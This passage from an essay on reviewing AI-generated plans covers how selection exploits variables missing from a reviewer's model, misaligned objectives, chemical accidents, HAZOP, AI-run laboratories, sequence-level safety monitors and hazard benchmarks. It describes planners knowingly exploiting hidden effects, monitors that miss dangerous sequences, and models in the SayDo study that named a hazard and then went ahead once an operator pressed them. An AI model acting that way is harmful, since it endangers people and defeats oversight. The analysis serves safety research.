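A small calculation shows how much difference this can make. A planner generates 10,000 candidate plans. Ten of them use an effect that is missing from the reviewer's model, and each of these would cause harm with probability 0.9. The other 9,990 are harmless. The risk of a plan drawn at random is

(10 × 0.9) / 10,000 = 0.0009

Given enough data, a reviewer who fits a model to the results of randomly drawn plans will arrive at about this figure, and it will be correct. A record of 1,000 such plans has about a 41% chance of containing no harmful outcome, so the reviewer may never have seen the harm.

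Now suppose the planner scores every plan for apparent benefit and submits the one with the highest score. The scores of the ordinary plans follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The hidden effect is useful, so the scores of the ten have mean 3 and the same standard deviation. Let φ be the standard normal density and Φ(x) the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The chance that one of the ten comes top is

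∫ 10 φ(x − 3) Φ(x − 3)⁹ Φ(x)⁹⁹⁹⁰ dx ≈ 0.857

The factors before the last one give the probability density for the best of the ten scoring x, and the last factor is the chance that all 9,990 ordinary plans score below x. On average, the best ordinary plan scores about 3.85 and the best of the ten about 4.54. The submitted plan therefore causes harm with probability 0.857 × 0.9, or about 0.77, more than 850 times the reviewer's figure.

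The result depends heavily on how much the hidden effect helps:

| Mean score of the ten plans | Chance that one of them comes top | Risk of the top plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| 1 | 2.9% | 0.026 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.27 |
| 3 | 86% | 0.77 |

When the hidden effect doesn't change the score, each of the ten plans is as likely to come top as any other, so the best-scoring plan is no riskier than a random one. If the effect lowers the score by one point, selection reduces the risk, because one of the ten then comes top only about once in 75,000 searches. A missing variable therefore makes selection dangerous only if the hidden effect also raises the score, as the stray physical influences did in the evolved circuits.

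This assumes the planner cares only about the score. A planner that knows about the effect and profits from it in some other way, like the nutrition service with the juice contract, could submit one of the ten every time. The risk would then be 0.9, however the effect changed the score.

The risk also grows as the planner compares more plans. Suppose the ten plans again have a mean score of 3, but the planner compares only ten plans drawn at random from the 10,000 and submits the best. The risk is then about 0.008. It rises to 0.06 with 100 plans and to 0.30 with 1,000. Some proposals therefore have the planner choose at random among good plans instead of taking the best.

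The exact numbers shouldn't be taken too seriously, because they depend on the scores being normally distributed. The normal curve's tail thins out so fast that very few ordinary plans can match a group whose mean score is three standard deviations higher. If both groups' scores instead follow a fatter-tailed Laplace distribution with the same means and standard deviations, one of the ten scores highest only about 6.5% of the time. The risk is then about 0.06, which is much lower than 0.77 but still about 65 times the average.

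A very high score can be a warning. If ordinary scores follow a normal curve, there is only about a 3% chance that any of 9,990 ordinary plans will score above 4.5. A reviewer who knew this could reasonably suspect that a plan scoring 4.6 was doing something unusual. But the reviewer would need to know how ordinary scores are distributed far out in the tail, where there are few data.

### Leaving something out of the goal

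In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a well-known theorem about a similar omission, but in what an AI system is told to pursue. They imagine a person who cares about L attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only J of them. The person's utility U increases with every attribute. The attributes draw on shared resources, so beyond some point the robot can raise one only by lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum below which it can't fall.

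The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Well-being is very hard to measure, so they tell the system to increase only revenue and engagement. Total utility rises at first, then levels off and falls until it is lower than at the start. The same happens when the objective is any other pair of the four attributes.

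The first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective is at its minimum in that state. This is because if an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes. The state would therefore not have been the best one for the robot.

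This might be harmless if the minimum were tolerable, so the main theorem adds conditions. For any level of utility u, however low, the robot will eventually push utility down to u or below if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete objective of the kind the paper studies exactly when the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact (closed and bounded) for every u. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. One way to meet the condition is for each attribute to bring less and less extra utility, relative to the resources it takes, as it grows.

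The theorem depends on these assumptions. If the omitted attribute doesn't compete with the others for resources, the robot gains nothing by lowering it. If the attribute's minimum isn't very low, the loss is limited. The theorem also concerns optimisation that continues without limit towards a fixed objective, so it doesn't imply that a modest amount of optimisation is harmful. In the recommendation example, the early optimisation helped.

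A goal can also go badly wrong without omitting anything. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent earns a large reward M at its true goal, but then has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can earn more. The designers mistakenly also give it M/20 for being at a stepping stone on the way. If the wait is long enough, the agent earns more per unit of time by staying at the stepping stone forever, so it never tries to reach the goal.

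Leaving a variable out of a forecast is a different mistake from leaving it out of a goal. The designers of the recommendation system care about well-being and would reject the plan if they saw an accurate forecast of well-being collapsing. The daughter's goal already includes protecting her father's muscles. She approves the grapefruit because her forecast shows no harm to his muscles, and rewriting her goal would not change that forecast.

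The damage also arises differently. Under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's assumptions, the robot always has a reason to deplete whatever its objective omits, because doing so frees resources. An effect missing from a forecast may be harmful or beneficial, and selection favours it only if it raises the score.

The two mistakes can occur together. A planner rewarded whenever the reviewer approves is in effect optimising the reviewer's forecast, so its objective leaves out whatever the forecast leaves out. If protecting the omitted thing takes money or effort that could improve the forecast outcome, the planner has a reason to neglect it, much as in the theorem.

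Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies for incomplete goals. One is to have the robot hold all the omitted attributes constant, which they admit is difficult when the set is large and unknown. The other is to let the person revise the objective at regular intervals, naming the attributes that matter most then. This can guarantee improvement if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. But the person also has to know the state of each attribute, and a reviewer who is missing a variable does not.

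### Why most detail washes out

Missing variables are not always this dangerous, because coarse models can work well without them. A litre of gas contains around 10²² molecules, yet engineers predict its behaviour very well from pressure, volume, temperature and quantity. To explain this, Wentworth's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* describes an abstraction as a summary of whatever information about one part of the world is relevant far away from it. The exact path of a molecule affects its neighbours, but after many collisions it has no predictable effect across the room.

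*The Telephone Theorem* develops this idea through the children's game in which people whisper a message down a line and the errors pile up. Let M₀ be the detailed state of some object, and let M₁, M₂ and so on be the layers of its surroundings, each affected only by the one before. The amount that layer n reveals about the object, its mutual information with M₀, can stay the same or fall with each layer, but it can't rise. *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* includes a proof that nothing is lost between two layers only if they always support the same conclusions about the object:

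P(M₀ | m₁) = P(M₀ | m₂), for every pair of states m₁ and m₂ that can occur together

So the only information left far away is what each layer passes on intact. In a sealed, insulated box of gas, the total energy survives this way.

The theorem is less powerful than it sounds. The losses had to stop eventually because the quantity never rises and cannot go below zero. The theorem doesn't show how many layers this takes or how much information is left at the end. The claim that very little is left in most systems is empirical, although the success of science is fairly good evidence for it.

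*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a later result about two agents with different concepts. Suppose a summary of a system can be worked out from any one part, and once it is known, the parts carry no further information about each other. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium has both properties, at least approximately, for chunks of the gas that are far apart. The rotation speed of a gear, an example from *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, can likewise be worked out from many different patches of its metal. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if one agent uses such a summary, then any variables another agent uses that fully explain how the parts are related must also determine that summary.

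This is encouraging for plan review, because even a planner with very strange concepts would have something in its model that determines the temperature. But the proof assumes that both agents make the same predictions about what they can observe. The planner that knows about the enzyme expects the father's muscles to hurt, and the daughter doesn't expect this, so the guarantee doesn't apply in the case where she needs it. Summaries of this kind also don't exist for every system.

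The strongest reason for optimism is that a detail missing from the reviewer's model is usually missing from the planner's too. In the popular example described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008), a butterfly flaps its wings in Argentina and causes a tornado in Texas three weeks later. No reviewer's model includes the butterfly, but a planner could not use it as a weapon without knowing about every other disturbance in the atmosphere to extraordinary precision. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) argues more generally that chaos makes some predictions impossible for any intelligence. A planner can cause such an effect by accident, but it can't use one to bring about a particular result.

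### When a planner can keep the detail from washing out

Players of Telephone can keep a message intact by writing it down and passing the paper along. Much of engineering preserves small details in a similar way. The teeth of two keys may differ by only a fraction of a millimetre, but that difference decides whether a vault opens, even if the locksmith cut the key years ago in another city. The metal preserves the detail, and the lock turns it into a large effect. A model that described keys only by their weight and length would work well for posting them but fail completely for security.

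Details also don't average out when the harm happens close to its cause. Grapefruit acts on an enzyme in the same gut that absorbs the statin, with no long chain of collisions in between to scramble the effect.

A planner has only limited power over the badly heated room. The planner could make one corner dangerously hot while the average stayed at 70°F, but moving air would start to even out the difference. Keeping the corner hot would require a machine running there continuously, and the reviewer might notice the machine or its electricity bill. Controlling the individual molecules would be far harder, because the planner would have to measure and steer an enormous number of them while collisions magnified every small error.

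To exploit an omitted detail reliably, a planner needs some control over it and something that carries its effect through to the outcome. In a volume of still air, a planner can't control single molecules, and nothing carries their individual effects through to the outcome. Living bodies and electronic devices provide many ways to do both, since cells copy and amplify molecular signals, and transistors let small voltages control larger currents. A coarse model's good record with ordinary plans is therefore much better evidence about selected plans for heating a room evenly than about selected plans for a drug or a circuit.

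## Can steps that each look safe add up to a hazard?

If the daughter checked the grapefruit juice and the statin separately, she would correctly find each one safe and still approve the harmful menu. The chemical industry's accident record shows that people often miss combinations like this one, even though they are already documented and should be the easiest for a reviewer to catch.

### Forty approvals and 780 pairs

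In step-by-step review, the reviewer approves each action separately, so a 40-step plan takes 40 decisions. A plan with n steps contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs of steps and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, so this one has 780 pairs and 9,880 triples. It has 2⁴⁰ − 41, or about 1.1 trillion, groups of two or more steps.

The total harm from the plan can be written as a sum:

harm = Σ aᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼ + Σ cᵢⱼₖ + …

Here aᵢ is the harm that step i does alone, bᵢⱼ is the extra harm from doing both i and j, and cᵢⱼₖ is any further harm that appears only when i, j and k are all done. A reviewer who checks one step at a time looks only at the 40 a terms. If they are all zero, the reviewer approves the plan, however large the other terms are. Checking each step more carefully doesn't help, because no single step contains information about the b and c terms.

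Whole-plan review means judging all the steps together, including how they interact. For a 40-step plan, a reviewer who spent five minutes on each pair of steps would need 65 hours, and checking every group of three at the same rate would take more than 800 hours.

The job is usually easier than these numbers suggest. Two steps in different buildings can't interact if nothing passes between them. The reviewer can also keep a running record of each vessel's contents and temperature, and check each new step against it. This takes only 40 checks, and it can catch a late step that reacts with something an early step left behind. But the record has to include the right variables, and the daughter's record would leave out the enzyme.

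A computer could check all 780 pairs against a table of known interactions almost instantly. For known hazards, the number of combinations is therefore less of an obstacle than getting someone to run the check.

### What 167 chemical accidents had in common

The best evidence on this comes from *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002), a U.S. Chemical Safety Board report on 167 serious incidents involving uncontrolled chemical reactions in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001. Forty-eight of them killed a total of 108 people. Contact between incompatible chemicals caused 36% of the incidents. Another 35% were runaway reactions, in which a reaction releases heat faster than the equipment can remove it, and the heat speeds up the reaction.

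American regulators mostly dealt with such dangers by listing chemicals. The workplace safety agency, OSHA, listed 137 highly hazardous substances, 38 of them because of their reactivity. It chose those 38 using a fire-safety scale that rates instability from 0 to 4. More than half of the 167 incidents involved chemicals that neither OSHA's process safety rules nor those of the Environmental Protection Agency covered. In about 60%, the chemicals either had no rating on the fire-safety scale or were rated 0, meaning normally stable even in a fire. Only 10% involved chemicals rated 3 or 4.

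Longer lists would not have solved the problem, because they would still have covered only individual substances, the a terms in the sum above. The fire-safety scale rates how a substance behaves alone or with water, but not with other chemicals. Reactivity also depends on temperature, pressure, quantity and impurities. National and international regulatory lists included over 200,000 chemicals at the time, which makes about 20 billion possible pairs, even without considering temperature. The board concluded that "using lists of chemicals is an inadequate approach" and that regulators and companies should look at combinations and conditions instead.

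Over 90% of the incidents involved hazards already described in publicly available literature. Free or inexpensive software could also have helped, such as the Chemical Reactivity Worksheet, a government program that predicts what may happen when chemicals mix. The companies the board surveyed generally didn't use such tools.

The 90% figure somewhat overstates how much the literature would help a reviewer, because investigators searching after an explosion know which reaction to look up, while a reviewer beforehand has to suspect it or check every combination. The board also described its data as limited. Even if the true share were much lower, most of these accidents would belong to case (b), where the variable is known to science but not to the reviewer.

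### The explosion at T2 Laboratories

T2 Laboratories was a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, that made a fuel additive. On 19 December 2007, the cooling failed during its 175th batch and the reactor burst. The explosion was equivalent to about 640 kilograms of TNT. It killed four people, including one of the company's two owners, and injured 32, most of whom worked at neighbouring businesses.

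In the first step of the process, a molten metal reacted with another ingredient in a solvent. This produced heat, as the owners expected. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) describes what happened when investigators repeated the recipe in sealed test cells. The intended reaction took place at about 177°C. Above 199°C, a second, much more violent reaction began between the metal and the solvent. The temperature then rose by about 1,300°C per minute, and the test cells burst.

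The owners probably didn't know about this second reaction. One of them, a chemist, had developed the process in a one-litre glass vessel and never heated it above 193°C, so the tests stopped about six degrees too soon. The glass vessel sometimes needed heating and never needed cooling, so the tests also didn't show how much cooling the factory would need. A larger vessel has less wall per litre through which to lose heat. The factory reactor, which depended on its cooling water, could hold roughly 9,000 times as much as the glass vessel. If the two had been the same shape, the reactor would have had only about a twentieth as much wall per litre.

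Several other decisions also seemed reasonable separately, but each was dangerous because of the same reaction, which none of them took into account. An owner chose a safety disc that could release the gas from normal operation, and it did so. But the disc was set to burst at 400 pounds per square inch, and once the second reaction had begun, a disc with that setting probably could not have saved the reactor, whatever its size. A disc set to burst at 75 would probably have released the pressure during the first reaction and prevented the second. The cooling system had no backup, which matters little if overheating only spoils a batch. At batch 42, the company increased the batch size by a third, and the board found no record of a new hazard analysis.

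T2 also had outside reviewers. The fire department inspected the site and practised for emergencies involving the metal, and a consultant worked through the environmental regulations. The company used none of the chemicals on the federal process safety lists, and the mixture from the first step did not meet the legal definition of a flammable liquid when OSHA tested it. None of these reviews covered what the ingredients would do together if they got too hot.

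Three of the first ten batches had produced unexpected heat, but T2 changed the recipe each time instead of repeating it to find the cause. One of the owners told employees he expected a fire at some point, but nobody there expected a large explosion.

T2 doesn't fit case (b) perfectly. Textbooks described runaway reactions well, but the board searched the literature and found nothing published about the specific reactive hazards of making this additive. The closest source was a 1960 patent, which suggested that the metal and solvent would react just above T2's normal operating temperature. Although the danger was barely documented, a chemist could have established it with standard laboratory equipment, as the board did in a series of 12 tests.

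### Asking what happens when something deviates

One of T2's design consultants had recommended a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). The board found no evidence that T2 carried one out.

The British chemical company ICI developed the method in the 1960s. A team that includes designers, operators and safety specialists divides the process into sections and agrees what each is supposed to do. It then combines each relevant quantity, such as flow, temperature or pressure, with a short list of guide words: no, more, less, reverse, as well as, part of and other than. For each combination that describes a meaningful deviation from the design, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow anywhere in the plant, and whether existing safeguards are enough. If nobody knows the answer, someone has to find out before the design goes ahead.

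For T2's first step, part of the discussion might have gone like this:

| Guide word | Deviation | Question for the team |
|---|---|---|
| No | No cooling water reaches the reactor | How hot would the mixture get? |
| More | The temperature goes above the intended range | Does anything else start to react? |
| Less | The stirrer slows down or stops | Does unreacted material build up? |
| As well as | Residue from the last batch is in the vessel | What does it do to this one? |

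The second question is the important one. The team could ask it without knowing about the metal and the solvent, and an answer of "we don't know" would be a reason to run a test. The board thought a comprehensive study would probably have identified the need for testing, as well as the limits of the cooling and the safety disc.

The method also keeps the number of cases manageable. With seven guide words and five quantities, each section has at most 35 deviations, so a process with 40 sections has at most 1,400. Doubling the number of sections only doubles the number of deviations. The team finds many interactions by following a single deviation through the plant, without listing every group of steps.

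Teams usually consider one deviation at a time, so they can miss accidents that need two unrelated failures. They also vary only the quantities on their list, and they can judge the effects only as well as they know the chemistry. More fundamentally, the method assumes the design is safe when everything goes as intended. T2's reactor exploded because of a deviation that the guide words would lead a team to consider, but the grapefruit menu harms the father when he follows it exactly. A team studying that menu would ask about too much juice or none, and would question the normal glass only if its list of quantities included something that connects the juice to the statin.

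It is hard to know how many hazards these studies miss, because a true miss rate would require a complete list of the hazards in a plant, including those nobody has found. Accidents give only indirect evidence. Information about causes was available for just 20% of the 167 incidents, or about 33, and more than 60% of those involved inadequate practices for identifying or evaluating hazards. That figure includes companies with poor procedures as well as any that did no study at all, so it doesn't measure how often a well-run study fails. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board noted that the federal rules required many plants to analyse their hazards but didn't explicitly require them to consider reactive ones. A company could therefore complete the required analysis without considering reactive hazards.

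### Laboratories run by AI agents

Automated laboratories make step-by-step approval less practical, because they carry out far more steps than a person can follow. AutoDNA, a system that a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in *Nature* in November 2026, turns requests in ordinary language into molecular biology experiments. According to *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026), a news report in Chinese, AutoDNA divides the work among specialised AI agents that search the literature, choose reagents, design the experiment, write code for the instruments, analyse the results and then revise the plan. The system presents each instrument to the agents as a simple service, with a description of what it does and how to call it.

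In the longest demonstration, AutoDNA stored digital information in DNA and read it back correctly, using 11,382 hardware operations. Approving them one at a time, at ten seconds each, would take more than 31 hours, and checking whether any two are hazardous together would mean reviewing about 65 million pairs. Nobody could sensibly approve the operations individually, but many are presumably repetitive, so a reviewer could group them.

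AutoDNA checks its instrument code in a simulation before running it. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, gives the example of a program that tries to take a measurement before the sample is in the instrument. The simulation might catch that mistake, but it would not show whether the experiment was a good idea. Turner quotes James Zou, who makes this point in a commentary accompanying the AutoDNA paper: "Operational safety is not the same as biosecurity." Operational safety means that the equipment works as intended, while biosecurity means preventing people from misusing biology. Zou wants laboratories to screen proposed experiments before running them.

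The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks objects instead that people aren't watching closely enough. "You set up this operation, and then you're not in the loop," Lucks told *Nature*. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's authors, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, with steps that require human authorisation and a way to monitor and pause experiments.

In reply, Chen largely accepts the criticism. Someone who authorises one operation at a time will miss interactions between them for the same reason as any other step-by-step reviewer, so the authorisation would have to cover the whole experiment. The current risk shouldn't be exaggerated, though. As Turner points out, people built the system, prepared the reagents, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some results, and the demonstrations used only nucleic acids, not cells or animals.

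Neither of the two kinds of safety that Zou distinguishes covers an accidental interaction between two permitted steps, which can happen even when the instruments work perfectly and the scientist has good intentions. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that policymakers have concentrated on deliberate misuse and should pay more attention to accidents. It predicts that AI will increase both the amount of biological work and the number of inexperienced people doing it. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) identifies mundane dangers, including contamination, mixed-up samples and unnoticed failures. These also make a reviewer's running record unreliable, because a tube may no longer contain what the record lists.

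### Checking the whole sequence

*SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a reviewing program works better when it reads the entire history of a plan before each step than when it judges each step separately. The study started with an existing system of AI research agents that has a safety monitor for individual tool calls, such as a database search or a request to run an instrument. It added a checker that sees each proposed call together with all the earlier ones. The checker assesses whether the research request is harmful, whether the call is unsafe alone, and whether the whole sequence is leading to something dangerous. It can allow, change or block the call.

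The checker caught 78.8% of the dangerous sequences that the single-step monitor had missed. In a separate comparison using one language model, adding the checker raised the share of safe tool calls from 78.1% to 89.7%. The researchers also tried passing warnings from one stage of the research to the next, so that the agents would still see a concern about the original idea when they planned the experiment. Passing warnings alone raised the share only to 79.2%, but both changes together raised it to 92.5%.

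This is good evidence that seeing the whole sequence helps, and it shows that counting can take little work, since the checker makes one judgement per call. The checker still missed about a fifth of the sequences that the monitor had failed to catch. The models were also old by 2026 standards, so newer ones might do better. A more lasting problem is that the checker used the same language model as the agents it was checking. If the model lacked information about an interaction, neither the agents nor the checker would detect it.

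These detection rates also don't measure false alarms, which matter more as the reviewer considers more combinations. If a reviewer examined all 780 pairs of steps in a harmless 40-step plan and wrongly objected to 1% of them, it would raise about eight objections. The same error rate on groups of three steps would add nearly 100 more. People who read lists like that will probably start ignoring them.

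### Do AI systems and experts recognise hazards?

A reviewer who sees the whole plan still has to recognise a dangerous combination. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 AI models on laboratory safety. One part had 765 multiple-choice questions, some with pictures. The other had 404 realistic laboratory scenarios, for which the models had to list the hazards or predict what would happen if something went wrong.

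OpenAI's GPT-4o did best on the written multiple-choice questions, getting 86.55% right. No model scored above 70% when asked to list hazards without options to choose from. On average, the models scored about 70% on the most common hazards but only 53% on dangers from improper operation. They also tended to overemphasize a few dramatic risks and leave out others.

One question GPT-4o got wrong was which pair of chemicals is more toxic together than the sum of their separate effects. It chose two substances that it correctly recognized as damaging the liver, but it wrongly reasoned that this similarity would make them reinforce each other, when their effects only add up.

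GPT-4o-mini, a small model, scored highest at listing hazards (67.85%), partly because it listed more of them. When Zhou and colleagues made every model list the same number of hazards, GPT-4o scored higher. A reviewer can therefore look more perceptive by naming more dangers, but this gives people more to read.

Human experts also miss many errors. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that in a test of finding errors in biological protocols, OpenAI's o4-mini found 45.1% and human experts found 38.4%. If their misses were unrelated, using both would still leave about a third of the errors undetected, and they probably overlook some of the same ones. On a different test of questions about protocols, the best model score mentioned was DeepSeek-R1's 76.9%, slightly below the human score of 79.0%.

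The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, consists of difficult practical questions about why virology experiments go wrong. Expert virologists with internet access scored about 22% on questions within their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. Diagnosing a failed experiment and predicting that one will hurt someone are different tasks, but both require noticing how the details of a procedure affect each other. Given these results, it is hard to treat human experts as a safe standard that AI has yet to reach.

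Newer tests measure what AI systems do about hazards as well as what they know. *LABSHIELD* (2026) tests hazard recognition and safe planning from the viewpoint of someone working in the laboratory, where dangers such as transparent glassware can be hard to see. The most informative recent results come from *SayDo* (Alt, 2026), which gave six current models harmless instructions in scenes that contained a hidden hazard. For example, a model might be told to empty leftovers into a waste beaker when one leftover is bleach and the beaker holds acid. The information needed to spot the danger was always available. Each task appeared in several forms, from a question in a chat to full control of a simulated robot arm.

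Across all the models, the share of dangerous actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the simulated robot. The three open-weight models accounted for the increase. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for instance, went from 2% to 80%. OpenAI's two models stayed at or below 10%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 varied between 11% and 31% without a clear trend.

Ignorance explains only some of these failures. In 73% of the dangerous episodes, the model had pointed out the hazard before going ahead. Often it had first refused, then given in when the simulated operator insisted without offering any new information about the hazard. When models controlled the robot, however, they never mentioned the hazard in 32% of the dangerous episodes.

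The task with bleach and acid was one of the easiest. The models acted dangerously in 15 of 360 episodes, or about 4%. In a similar task, where the two bottles for making a solution contained bleach and acid, they acted dangerously in 46 of 360, or about 13%. These results are encouraging for a combination that bleach labels warn about, but they are weaker evidence about obscure combinations. The study had only eleven tasks, and the models used a low level of reasoning, so the exact percentages may not apply to a reviewer that reasons for longer.

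### If the hazard is in print, can a well-read reviewer supply it?

The hopeful argument is that if over 90% of chemical accidents involve published hazards, and a language model has been trained on far more chemistry than any safety committee has read, then adding one to the committee should prevent many accidents. The model can also compare hundreds of pairs of steps without the lapses in attention that affect human reviewers.

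The evidence supports a good part of this. AI models have matched or beaten experts at some kinds of troubleshooting, and the best current ones usually avoid dangers that are visible in the scene. The alarming results from robot control are also less relevant to a reviewer, who reads a plan and gives a verdict, a job closer to the chat version of Alt's tasks. A company like T2, which had no one experienced in reactive chemistry, would very likely have benefited.

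But access to the literature doesn't guarantee that a model will use it well. Models often performed worse when Zhou and colleagues gave them retrieved documents, though this may have improved since 2024. In the Ginkgo experiments, a model with broad knowledge of the literature scored proposed plates, and its scores had no obvious relation to the results, although it was judging the plates' promise, not their safety. A reviewer can also recognise a danger and still approve the plan when somebody pushes back, as Alt's results show. Formally requiring the planner to answer the reviewer's first objection with evidence would help more with that problem than further reading.

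A plan may also leave out information the reviewer needs. T2's recipe listed the ingredients and the normal temperature, but it would not have shown that the cooling system had no backup or that the company ran the system's parts until they failed. An AI that saw only the recipe could have known all the published chemistry and still underestimated the risk. If it had also seen the drawings and maintenance records, it could have asked what would happen if the cooling water stopped. The 1960 patent would then have been a good reason to test the mixture at a higher temperature before building the plant.

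## What happened when no expert knew the variable that mattered?

A better-read reviewer might have prevented the T2 explosion, but reading more doesn't help if nobody has discovered the effect yet. In the cases below, the planner knew about as little as the reviewer.

Cases where no expert knew the variable that mattered are hard to find. In most of the famous examples, people in another field knew part of the answer, or someone inside the project had raised the possibility. The popular account of what the experts didn't know can also be wrong, as it seems to be for the largest American nuclear test.

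### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated an experimental hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, and its fallout reached islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

The usual explanation is that the designers missed a variable. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. When a neutron hits the lighter one, lithium-6, the reaction produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers supposedly treated the heavier one, lithium-7, as inert, although fast neutrons can make tritium from it too. Brookings, the American research institution, also attributes the error to scientists not realising how much the lithium fuel would contribute.

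Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call the lithium-7 explanation false. Modern calculations at Los Alamos, where they work, show that lithium-7 added little to the yield. A colleague at Livermore, the other main American weapons laboratory, got similar results using separate codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect an error elsewhere, perhaps in the equations for how the bomb's materials behave under extreme conditions, and think the real cause may never be fully understood. Outsiders can't easily repeat these calculations, but the agreement between the two laboratories is stronger evidence than there was for the lithium-7 explanation.

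That story has some basis. Los Alamos treated lithium-7 very crudely in the early 1950s, and the first published observation of this tritium-producing reaction appeared in the month of the test. But Bates and Chadwick argue that physicists already knew enough about lithium-7 to expect the reaction. By July, Los Alamos had a good estimate of the reaction's size, mostly from existing measurements. So even if lithium-7 had caused the error, experts could have worked out the missing variable in advance.

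The unexpected yield also wasn't the main reason fallout reached the islands. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, a history published by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, report that the designers had told the test's scientists that 15 megatons was possible. The planners based their safety measures for people on the maximum yield. A later 7-megaton test also produced an enormous cloud, so the islands would have been contaminated at the predicted yield too.

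The real failure was in the fallout forecast. The forecasters considered the winds at each height, the size of the particles and how fast they would fall. They assumed that the fallout would come from a column 24 kilometres wide that reached to the stratosphere, and that anything higher would stay up until it had spread out and lost most of its radioactivity. This was a reasonable inference from a similar test in 1952, after which researchers could account for only about 5% of the debris.

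The forecasters also added safety margins by counting fallout for 12 hours instead of 6, including smaller particles than before, and widening the danger zone by 15 degrees on each side instead of 10. These margins applied to variables already in the model and did not cover the top of the cloud, which spread to about 160 kilometres across and dropped coarse coral debris almost immediately. Within five hours, potentially lethal fallout was landing on uninhabited islands of Rongelap Atoll, about 180 kilometres away. It later exposed about 665 residents of the region to excessive radiation.

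The scientists recognised the cause almost at once and finished a first detailed analysis within a week. But Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, publicly blamed a change in the wind, although the important high-altitude winds had been within about ten degrees of the forecast.

A scientist named Plank had reported possible fallout from the top of the 1952 cloud, and the planners did not consider it proven that the stratosphere would trap debris. But they calculated that any debris from that height would take more than 12 hours to land and would no longer be dangerous. They knew about the variable but gave it a value near zero, a mistake more like the daughter's wrong figure for orange juice than like not knowing the variable existed. Kunkle and Ristvet worked for institutions connected with the test, so their defence of its planners calls for some caution, but their account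 of the forecast is detailed and far from flattering.

### The antibody TGN1412

The German company TeGenero developed the antibody TGN1412 to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis. It attached to CD28, a protein on T cells, which direct much of the immune response. It could activate these cells without the other signal they normally need. In animals, it mainly multiplied the T cells that restrain the immune system, so TeGenero hoped it would calm an overactive one.

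The British medicines regulator and an ethics committee approved the first trial in people. They had evidence on the drug's purity, its effects on animals and the proposed dose. Monkeys had tolerated 500 times the starting dose, and they seemed a good model because the part of CD28 that the antibody binds looked the same in monkeys and humans.

On 13 March 2006, six healthy volunteers at Northwick Park Hospital in London received the drug and two received a placebo. Within about 90 minutes, the six began to fall ill with a cytokine storm, in which immune cells flood the body with signalling proteins. All six suffered multiple organ failure (Day, 2006, *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*) but survived. The two on placebo had no such reaction. TeGenero called the effects "unpredicted" in The Scientist's *Drug effect blamed in UK trial*.

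The government appointed an expert group under Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine. According to Science|Business' *New approaches needed to make sure Phase I trials are safe*, the group found no evidence of any cause other than an "on target" effect, meaning the antibody had acted on the protein it was designed for. The group also saw an "inherent hazard" in drugs that act specifically on one species, because they have weaker effects in the animals used to test them.

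The more precise explanation came four years later, in 2010, when British researchers reported that one type of human T cell, the CD4 effector memory cell, carries the antibody's target protein, CD28, while the same type in the monkeys used for testing does not. These cells can release large amounts of signalling proteins. The reviewers had compared CD28 itself in the two species, but not which cells carried it. Standard tests on human blood cells had not revealed the danger either, because the antibody did little when floating freely in solution. It provoked a strong response when researchers later fixed it to a surface.

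Specialists already knew about the general danger because transplant doctors had seen milder cytokine reactions to another T-cell-activating antibody since the 1980s. But no one knew about the difference between human and monkey cells, so an immunologist might have given a reviewer a general warning but no reason to distrust the monkey results. An immunologist could have found the difference by using existing laboratory methods to compare the cells.

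Duff's group made 22 recommendations, including getting independent expert advice before high-risk trials and, as Applied Clinical Trials reports, sharing information about unpublished trials and their adverse reactions. Regulators also adopted more cautious rules for choosing a first dose. Independent advice and shared results help most when somebody has already seen the problem.

### Chlorofluorocarbons

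Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride. When they leaked, these gases could poison people, and some could catch fire. In the late 1920s, Thomas Midgley's team at General Motors looked for a nontoxic, nonflammable replacement with a suitable boiling point. They chose chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs. In 1930, Midgley demonstrated one to the American Chemical Society by inhaling it and exhaling to put out a candle. The chemists were right about the dangers they considered, since CFCs are much safer in a kitchen than the gases they replaced.

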